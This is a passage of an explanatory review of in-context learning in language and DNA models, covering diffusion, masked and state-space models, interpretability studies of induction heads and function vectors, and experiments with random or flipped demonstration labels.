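GPT-3 was a transformer trained to predict the next token of text written mostly by people. Human language, next-token prediction and the transformer could each be necessary for in-context learning. If a model that lacks one of them still learns from demonstrations in its prompt, that one isn't necessary.

### DNA instead of human language

Several explanations of in-context learning rely on features of language, such as the parallel phrases that Chen and colleagues removed from training text. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), Breslow, Mishra and colleagues looked for the ability in Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA (A, C, G or T). They compared it with the base models of Qwen3, a family of language models. The largest models they tested, Evo2 with 40 billion weights and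 Qwen3 with 14 billion, were trained with similar amounts of computation.

The tasks were 100 rules that turn one string of eight zeros and ones into another. For example, flipping every bit and then setting the first four to zero turns 01011100 into 00000011. Breslow and colleagues wrote 0 and 1 as two random DNA letters for Evo2 and as two random digits for Qwen3, with no separator between input and output. With 7 for 0 and 3 for 1, the example becomes 7373337777777733. The symbols changed from trial to trial, so the models could not rely on a fixed meaning.

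Each prompt contained between 1 and 128 demonstrations. In both families, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling added a similar number of points. With 128 demonstrations, the two larger Evo2 models exceeded 40 per cent, and the largest Qwen3 model approached 35 per cent. The query was never among the demonstrations, so the models could not look up its answer. Always giving the most common output in the prompt scored lower and did not improve with more demonstrations.

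These figures do not show that Evo2 is better than Qwen3 at learning in context. On the rule "copy the input", the largest Qwen3 model was right in only one of eight trials, compared with five of eight for the largest Evo2. But Qwen3 models easily learn to copy when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Long runs of a few symbols are normal in DNA but rare in text, so the encoding probably lowered Qwen3's scores. Writing the strings as ordinary zeros and ones raised its scores greatly, but its training data had included such strings. Breslow and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that Evo2 can learn in context, not as a ranking of the models.

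The training data may also affect which rules a model can learn. On a rule that ends by shifting the string one place to the right, Qwen3 answered correctly in all eight trials and Evo2 in four. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo2 finds shifts hard because they are rare in DNA, where a shift of one letter can ruin a protein. Eight trials per rule are too few to be sure.

Few-shot learning therefore doesn't require training on human language, but it may require some of the statistical features that language has. DNA also contains repeats and recurring motifs, and Breslow and colleagues accept that properties common to both kinds of data could matter. Their experiment can't show whether next-token prediction is necessary, because Evo2 is autoregressive. Evo2 differs from Qwen3 in architecture as well as data, because it combines attention with convolutional layers, which apply learned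 filters to the sequence.

### Filling in blanks

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides of them. Before GPT-3, developers mostly fine-tuned these models for one task at a time, and many researchers assumed that the models could not learn from a prompt.

Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, tested whether DeBERTa, a masked model from 2020 with 1.5 billion weights, could learn from examples in the prompt without further training. To generate text, he put three blanks and an end marker after the prompt, added the model's prediction for the first blank to the prompt, and repeated the process. He used three blanks because with only one, the model tended to end the text, for example with a full stop.

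Scoring a given answer was harder. Hiding only the token being scored gives long words far too high a probability, because their pieces are easy to guess from one another. By this measure, "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" was seven orders of magnitude more probable than "super". Samuel reduced the problem by also hiding the two tokens after the one he was scoring.

He then followed the GPT-3 tests and compared DeBERTa with the GPT-3 model of 1.3 billion weights. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for translation, which uses BLEU:

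| Task | DeBERTa, no demonstration | DeBERTa, several | GPT-3 1.3B, no demonstration | GPT-3 1.3B, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 78.9 | 90.4 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 61.0 | 68.8 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| WiC (word senses) | 50.5 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| Romanian to English | 1.7 | 18.9 | 3.6 | 30.1 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 1.5 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 19.6 |

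DeBERTa clearly used the demonstrations, and on COPA and Winogrande it gained more from them than GPT-3 did. With one demonstration per task, it averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, while GPT-3 with 175 billion weights averaged 68.9. DeBERTa was much worse than GPT-3 at translation and factual questions. Samuel suggests, but did not test, that a masked model can often find a fact in the surrounding text during training, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights. DeBERTa's smaller, English-only training text could also explain its poor translations.

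Brown and colleagues guessed that GPT-3 did worse on tasks that compare two texts because it processes text in only one direction. DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, scored 62.2 per cent with several demonstrations on RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another. The similar-sized GPT-3 scored 50.9, so the guess may be right about tests like RTE. However, DeBERTa still scored at chance on WiC, so processing text in both directions was not enough for that task.

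### Text diffusion

A masked diffusion model also fills in blanks, but its training hides anything from almost none of the text to all of it. The best-known example is LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) described in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each text, training draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. The loss is

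$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\text{visible}})\right]$$

In a text of 100 tokens, training hides about 10 when $t=0.1$ and about 90 when $t=0.9$. Dividing by $t$ gives both cases the same weight. On average, this loss is at least the negative log-probability the model gives the text, so lowering it pushes the model towards the true distribution, much as next-token training does.

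To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. It predicts all the blanks at once, then turns some of the predictions back into blanks, typically those it gave the lowest probability. It repeats this until no blanks are left.

As in the earlier example of flipped review labels, this loss rewards a network for inferring a document's labeling convention from the visible labels, whether they come before or after the blank. Nie and colleagues similarly argue that in-context learning is a property of conditional generative models in general, not only autoregressive ones.

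Nie and colleagues compared LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model from Meta. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, LLaDA scored 65.9 per cent and Llama 65.4 per cent with five demonstrations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA scored 70.7 and Llama 53.1 with four demonstrations. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and Llama 57.6 with three. Nie and colleagues attribute LLaDA's strengths and weaknesses largely to differences in training data. They did not report the same tests without demonstrations, so these scores do not show how much the demonstrations helped.

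Xue, Li and Saha (2026), in *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models*, varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the query the same. They tested three diffusion models and the autoregressive Qwen3-8B on four tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, accuracy was higher with 16 demonstrations than with one. For LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, accuracy rose from 14.0 to 76.5 per cent on film reviews, a test of task learning because the labels were invented codes. It rose from 0 to 98.8 per cent on a task in an artificial language.

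The comparison with Qwen3 is less informative, because the diffusion models received the exact length of the correct answer, while Qwen3 had to predict where its answer should end. In a related test with four demonstrations, Xue and colleagues replaced the true lengths with predictions from a separate network. The diffusion models then kept only 35 to 48 per cent of their accuracy.

### Do diffusion models learn less from demonstrations?

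In the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) judge that few-shot learning appears weaker in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones, and they list this gap among the open problems. This is consistent with the results above, because a model can improve steadily with demonstrations and still improve less than another model, or reach a high score mostly from what it learned in training.

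An experiment on small models suggests one possible reason for a gap. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained autoregressive and diffusion transformers with the same architecture on the same text. They gave each model a sequence of 256 random tokens twice and measured how much the repetition helped it predict a token. Random tokens have no meaning, so any improvement had to come from the context.

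Both kinds of model learned to find and use the earlier copy, provided they had at least two layers. In the diffusion models, one attention head in the first layer recorded the token to the left of each blank and another recorded the token to the right. Heads in the second layer then found the token with the same neighbours in the other copy and copied it into the blank. This two-sided version of an induction head worked equally well whether the intact copy came before or after the blank.

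Repetition raised the log-probability that a two-layer autoregressive model assigned to the correct token by 3.46 nats, multiplying the probability by about 32. A two-layer diffusion model gained 4.39 nats when given the tokens on both sides of the blank, but only 2.23 nats, a factor of about 9, when given only those on the left. A standard few-shot prompt ends where the answer begins, so it provides useful context only on the left, the condition in which the diffusion model did worse than the autoregressive model. However, Catruna and Radoi used attention-only models with at most three layers, and copying random tokens is much simpler than most tasks in a prompt.

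The usual prompt layout may also put diffusion models at a disadvantage. An autoregressive model needs the query at the end, but a diffusion model can have demonstrations on both sides of it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Place the Query?*, kept four demonstrations in the same order and moved only the query. They tested LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model:

| Task | LLaDA, query first | LLaDA, query last | Dream, query first | Dream, query last |
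|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.4 | 70.8 | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 41.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 65.2 |
| Sudoku | 83.0 | 79.0 | 86.4 | 30.0 |

Someone who tested Dream only with the usual layout, which puts the query last, would have badly underestimated its ability to solve Sudoku. But that layout was better for mathematics and programming, so it cannot explain a general weakness. On GSM8K, it also led the models to fill in their answers nearly from left to right, as an autoregressive model does. With the query first, they worked inwards from both ends, which suits a calculation less well because each step depends on the one before.

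### Recurrent and state-space models

The results of Chan and Xie with LSTMs, described earlier, showed that networks without attention can learn from context on some tasks but not others. Newer alternatives to attention include state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. Mamba reads the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size summary at each step. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. The disadvantage is that the summary has to hold everything the model may need later.

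*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) reports that state-space models matched transformers on standard regression from examples and outperformed them on sparse parity, where the output depends on whether the number of ones in a few unknown positions is odd or even. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports that Mamba also came close to transformers on language tasks. Mamba is weaker at retrieving a particular item from the context, as expected of a model that compresses the context into a summary of fixed size. A hybrid of Mamba and attention outperformed both models on tasks where each struggled alone.

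For a single layer, the difference from attention is easy to write down. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, showed that a simplified Mamba layer computes the same kind of sum as the attention head in the gradient-descent construction, in which each label counts according to how well its input matches the query. Mamba multiplies each term by an extra weight:

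$$G_i=g_i\prod_{j>i}(1-g_j)$$

The gate $g_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from example $i$, and the product runs over everything after that example. Suppose a prompt has three examples with gates of 0.5. Apart from a common factor that comes from the query, their weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the most recent example counts most. If the third example is corrupted and the layer gives it a gate of 0.02, the weights become 0.245, 0.49 and 0.02, so the bad example has little effect and the other two count for more.

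Li and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a Mamba layer can classify correctly even when nearly all the examples in the prompt are corrupted. A simplified transformer layer without gates or softmax fails once half are corrupted. The Mamba layer has to train on prompts with a similarly high share of corrupted examples, and it can resist only corruptions that combine patterns from that training. The proof covers one layer and artificial data, and doesn't show that large Mamba models are more robust than large transformers.

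### What next-token prediction contributes

Next-token prediction was enough to produce in-context learning in GPT-3 and Evo2, but it isn't necessary, since DeBERTa and LLaDA learn in context without it. All four models were trained to predict missing parts of varied sequences from the parts they were given, and this may be the more general cause.

Next-token prediction still has practical advantages. Completing a few-shot prompt means predicting a continuation from earlier text alone, which is the task the model was trained on. Next-token training also computes a loss at every token, compared with 15 per cent of tokens for DeBERTa and about half, on average, for LLaDA. If a document repeats a small task ten times, a single pass trains the model to predict after every number of examples from zero to nine. Generation is simpler too, since the model predicts where the text ends and can reuse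 its computations for earlier tokens, whereas DeBERTa has to repeat them for every new token.

The objective's effect on the *strength* of in-context learning is harder to determine because the models differ in many other ways. DeBERTa was trained with more than three times as much computation as the GPT-3 model of similar size, making dozens of passes over a much smaller collection of text. It was then tested mostly with prompts designed for GPT-3. Llama 3 8B was trained on more than six times as many tokens as LLaDA. Any of these differences could create or hide a gap in few-shot scores.

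Catruna and Radoi avoided this problem by changing only the objective and the direction of attention, but their models were tiny. Nie and colleagues came closest at a larger scale. They trained autoregressive and diffusion models with identical architectures and 1 billion weights on the same data, and found similar overall performance on six tasks. However, they did not compare how much each kind of model gained from demonstrations.

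## Studies of the circuits inside models

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation, in this case turning demonstrations into an answer. In small networks, researchers have traced in-context learning to particular components, such as the pair-counting heads in Gibson's Markov-chain models and the two-sided copying heads in Catruna and Radoi's diffusion models. They have also looked for such components in language models trained on ordinary text.

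### Reading, removing and inserting activations

Each layer of a transformer adds to the vector at every position:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\sum_j a_{\ell j}+m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the small network that follows attention. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can change one and let the rest of the network run as usual.

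The simplest method is to record the activation vectors at some position and train a simple classifier to predict something from them, such as the task. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Researchers test whether a network needs a component by removing it, a method called ablation. They replace an attention head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measure how much accuracy falls. In another method, called patching, they insert an activation saved from a different run. For example, they might save a vector while the model processes a translation prompt, then insert it while the model processes a single English word. If the model then translates the word, the vector carried enough information to cause translation.

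### An induction head, token by token

The best-understood circuit in this field completes a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a transformer with two layers receives the tokens "kettle seven moss kettle". A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and records what it finds:

| Position | Token | What the first head records | Match with the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
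| 1 | kettle | nothing | no |
| 2 | seven | comes after "kettle" | yes |
| 3 | moss | comes after "seven" | no |
| 4 | kettle | comes after "moss" | no |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, its query matches a token that comes after "kettle". Its keys contain what the first head recorded, so only position 2 matches. If that position has a score of 4 and the others have 0, "seven" receives about 95 per cent of the attention. The head then copies "seven" into the vector at position 4, which raises its probability as the next token. If "seven" does come next, the same two heads raise the probability of "moss".

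A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this, because its key at position 2 contains information about "seven" but not "kettle". The procedure does not depend on the particular words, so it also works on combinations that never appeared in training. Some papers use "induction head" for the pair of heads, but here it means the second one.

### Induction heads appear suddenly

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 transformers at several points in training. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps.

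This difference was below 0.15 nats early in training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed. At 0.4 nats, the 500th token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

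The models' predictions also changed as expected. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred earlier in the text, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two changes at the same time need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

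$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. The key at "seven" can now contain information about "kettle" without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had feed-forward networks between attention layers, removing the heads still greatly reduced it. Olsson and colleagues were less sure that induction heads accounted for most in-context learning in these models, because the feed-forward networks also process what the heads produce.

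"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its large models. Its main evidence for them is that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time during training, in some cases with only 15 snapshots to compare. The paper acknowledges another possible explanation, that a network first learns to combine heads in different layers at this point, which would make other circuits possible as well.

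In a 40-layer model, researchers found induction heads that did more than copy. One prompt contained lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. When the model had to supply the number, one head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, compared with about 25 per cent if it had spread its attention evenly across the four categories. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, but a few examples cannot show how much.

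Another difficulty is that "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than earlier ones. This measure stayed at about 0.4 nats across models of many sizes, whereas the few-shot accuracy of the GPT-3 models rose steeply with size. The benefit a model gets from a long text is therefore different from its ability to do a task from demonstrations.

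### A vector that stands for the task

In 2023, two groups found that a model condenses the demonstrations into a vector that they could move to another prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They suggested that the early layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and the later layers apply it to the query $x$:

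$$\text{output}=f(x;\theta),\qquad \theta=A(S)$$

To test this, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated query, "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. They changed the query because a vector taken from the original prompt could already contain the answer, "Yellow". They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one, so the later layers could draw on the demonstrations only through this vector.

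Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without the vector or the demonstrations, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a vector as successfully formed when inserting it brings accuracy close to the few-shot level and above the zero-shot level. These vectors generally meet that definition.

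Hendel and colleagues tested whether inserting such a vector would still work when the prompt contained demonstrations of a different task. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, 95 per cent of the answers were correct "-ing" forms. With two other pairs of tasks, the answers matched the vector's task 77 and 78 per cent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They first recorded each head's average output $\bar a$ at the last token of many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, which made the right answer $y$ less likely, and replaced one head's output with its saved average. The head's score is the resulting gain in probability:

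$$s(a)=p(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt},\,a:=\bar a)-p(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt})$$

For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.10 after shuffling and 0.25 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues chose the ten of its 448 heads with the highest average scores. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. The researchers added it to the vector at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

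The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, which included antonyms, capital cities and translation into French:

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

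These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector recovers. The model kept more of that ability with shuffled demonstrations than with none, presumably because shuffled demonstrations still show what kind of answer to give.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but wrote "tous les jours" after the researchers added the French vector. Adding vectors can also be a way to steer a model deliberately.

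A function vector contains information beyond which answers are likely. Todd and colleagues converted each vector into probabilities for the next token, then built a new vector that reproduced the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. For antonyms, the new vector had an accuracy of 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. The new vector for capital cities did much better, at 58.1 per cent compared with 83.2 per cent, perhaps because the names of capitals are enough to identify the task.

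Some vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Adding the vector for "capital of the first country in a list" to the one for "copy the last item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", should give a vector for "capital of the last country". In GPT-J, this worked 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for ten demonstrations. For antonyms, the same method worked 7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for demonstrations.

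A single function vector extracted from prompts about some countries can make a model produce the capitals of others, so the capitals must come from the model's weights. All six tasks in the table are also common in ordinary text. Function vectors are therefore good evidence of a mechanism for task recognition, but weaker evidence about task learning.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

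Induction heads and function vectors offer competing explanations of few-shot learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every head a function-vector score, using Todd's method, and an induction score, which is the share of the head's attention that goes to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeats.

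They then took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

This relation complicates ablation, because removing induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. In a first test on 19 tasks, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test, keeping the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing the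 remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

When they also applied the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from their use of different measures.

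The comparison with induction heads somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers but induction heads by where they attend in random text. Most of the ablation tasks were not used to select the heads, but heads that affect some few-shot tasks are likely to matter on others.

The result also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested artificial token sequences whose patterns the models could learn only from the context. Removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, and made a model with 3 billion weights perform much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Some of the removed induction heads may also have carried function vectors, but induction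 probably matters more when the model cannot rely on a task it already learned in training.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven models from the Pythia family. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

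One possible reason is that induction is a simpler skill from which the network builds function vectors. Another is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance considerably. But it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A better test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function vectors still appear. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong, so something other than those heads must have produced the early gains.

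### How single demonstrations add up

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured these contributions, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector $v_i$. They then looked for weights $w_i$ that would reproduce the vector of the full prompt:

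$$v_{\text{full}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_i$$

Each demonstration's weight depended only on its position and was the same for every prompt in a batch. Even so, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 is a perfect match. Inserting the sum into a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect.

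On ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads attended more to later demonstrations. Wang and colleagues then mixed clear demonstrations with ambiguous ones to test whether content also affected attention. In a past-tense task, "cut → cut" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule "copy the word", whereas "go → went" is clear.

In one test with ten demonstrations, three were clear. When the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations, the clear ones received 32 per cent of the attention, slightly more than the 30 per cent an equal split would give them. When each demonstration could draw on earlier ones, the clear ones received 61 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, an example that fits two tasks equally well does not change the odds between them, so it makes sense to give it little weight.

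The demonstrations could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing the content they copy. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by patching in queries and keys from one run and values from another, in all four combinations of runs with and without attention between demonstrations. Suppose accuracy with the inserted vector is 40 per cent with neither improvement, 60 with better attention, 45 with better content and 70 with both. Better attention adds 20 points on its own and 25 when the content is already better, an average of 22.5. Better content adds an average of 7.5. In the real experiments, attention usually contributed more, while changes in content sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

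These results differ from the gradient-descent construction, where each demonstration counts according to how well its input matches the query. In most of the ambiguous tasks, a demonstration's influence depended on how clearly it identified the task. Replacing the query changed how much total attention the demonstrations received, but had less effect on which ones received it. Capitalisation tasks were an exception, because the query helped determine which demonstrations counted.

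*Counting Hypothesis* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) suggests that a model gives all examples about the same weight and in effect counts which context, such as geography, they share. Lee and Vijayan found shared components in the activations at separators and answers. This is only a correlation, and Wang and colleagues measured unequal weights, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea.

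### Circuits for classifying sentences

Demonstrations with whole sentences require an extra stage, because the model has to represent the sentence before it can compare it with others. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed a circuit with three steps. In the film-review prompt from earlier, it would work like this:

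1. The model builds up a representation of each review at the colon after "Sentiment".
2. Attention heads copy this representation to the label that follows, such as "negative", so that one position now describes both the review and its label.
3. At the final colon, other heads find the labels whose reviews resemble the new one and copy their content, which raises the probability of the matching label.

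The last two steps work like an induction head that matches similar texts instead of identical tokens. The second step would also address Song and colleagues' objection to the gradient-descent construction, because it brings each input and its label together.

Cho and colleagues studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights on six sentence-classification datasets. A simple classifier could predict the correct labels well from the activations at the colon. The heads in the second step copied the text in nearly the same way when the researchers replaced the correct label with a wrong one. Disabling the proposed steps greatly reduced accuracy, but the researchers also found other routes that work in parallel.

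Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, reached a compatible result by hiding parts of the demonstrations from the query after the model had processed them. With four demonstrations, Llama 2 7B sorted news articles into four topics with 85.0 per cent accuracy. Hiding the content words lowered accuracy only to 82.4 per cent, but hiding the template words, such as "Article:" and "Answer:", lowered it to 0.9 per cent, even though the labels stayed visible in both cases. By the time the query drew on the demonstrations, the template positions already held information from the content words. A score so far below chance suggests that the model had also stopped producing valid labels, so part of the drop may come from the model losing the answer format.

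### Structure the model represents but does not use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that reading activations can be misleading. They placed unrelated words on a grid, generated text by stepping at random from each word to a neighbour, and gave these sequences to four post-trained open models. As the text grew longer, the activations for neighbouring words became more similar, as earlier researchers had also found.

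One of their measures compares the distances between neighbours with the distances between all pairs:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{\text{neighbours}}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

Suppose three words lie on a line in the order A, B, C. If their activations are 0, 1 and 2, the measure is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. If the activations are 0, 2 and 1, it is 0.83. A lower value means the activations match the line better.

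The models usually predicted a valid next word when the sequence was part of their own reply. They did much worse when the same sequence was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a new reply. Their activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so a poorer representation cannot explain the difference.

In a second task, the prompt gave the sequence and then examples of a rule such as "give the word two steps below". Accuracy was low in most settings and reached about 40 per cent on a grid of 16 words. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the sequence with a list of each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so these models could learn the rule. The activations for the words matched the grid less well in the examples than in the sequence, which suggests that the models did not carry the structure over to the new task. Commercial reasoning models,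 which write out intermediate steps, did somewhat better but were still unreliable.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the response. Attention mixes information from nearby tokens, so words that often occur together could have similar activations as a by-product. Finding inert representations does not contradict the work on function vectors, because Hendel and Todd showed that inserting their vectors into a model changes its output.

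### What interventions prove

Inserting a vector proves that it can cause a behaviour in a particular network and prompt, but not that the network normally relies on that vector alone. Hendel's experiment with conflicting tasks is stronger evidence on this point, because the model mostly followed the vector even though the demonstrations were available. However, on two of the three task pairs, more than 20 per cent of the answers did not follow it.

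If two heads can do the same job, ablating (removing) either one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Ablation can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the head's function, because later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training. Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zeros reduces this problem, and removing random heads for comparison helps to detect it.

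Most of these experiments also use tasks with one short correct answer. Hendel and colleagues allowed only single-token answers, and Wang and colleagues describe their tasks as toys. With such tasks, researchers can easily measure how an intervention changes the probability of the right token. A request to summarise a report has many good answers that begin with different words, so the probability of any one word is weak evidence of whether the model is doing the task.

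Longer answers may also need a different mechanism. A single vector can represent "give the antonym", but a summary has to meet several requirements at once, and what the model needs from the context changes as it writes. Todd and colleagues added the function vector again at every new token, even for the short continuations in ordinary sentences. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina found in 2025 that complex tasks often need several vectors, according to Bai and colleagues. Hendel and colleagues left open whether their account extends to problems that require several reasoning steps.

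## Experiments that change the demonstrations

Demonstrations with wrong labels can separate task recognition from task learning. A model that only recognises the task should still answer well, while a model that learns the rule from the pairs should follow the wrong labels. For film reviews with two equally common verdicts, the two strategies predict these results:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Accuracy if the model only recognises the task | Accuracy if the model learns only from the pairs |
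|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50% |
| Flipped ("negative" for good reviews) | High | Far below 50% |
| Meaningless ("foo" and "bar") | About 50% | High |

Accuracy here means agreement with the true verdict or, for meaningless labels, with the code that the demonstrations use.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones. They tested six models, from the 774-million-weight GPT-2 to the base version of GPT-3, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six of these for the two largest models. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

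With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so the experiments also included prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J kept 97 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. On classification tasks it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no demonstrations.

The researchers then changed other features of the demonstrations, and the results depended on how they scored the answers. Direct scoring compares the probability of each label after the review, while channel scoring compares the probability of the review after each label.

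| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sentences from an unrelated source replace the inputs | Loss of 3 to 16 points in three of four combinations of model and scoring method |
| Random English words replace the labels | Further loss of 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

Seeing the right set of labels helped much more with direct scoring, perhaps because the model then has to produce the label. Pairing each input with a label also mattered. One of the six models, MetaICL, is a GPT-2 that its developers had trained further on prompts full of demonstrations. In classification, it kept 95 per cent of the benefit when the demonstrations were unrelated sentences with labels drawn at random from the right set.

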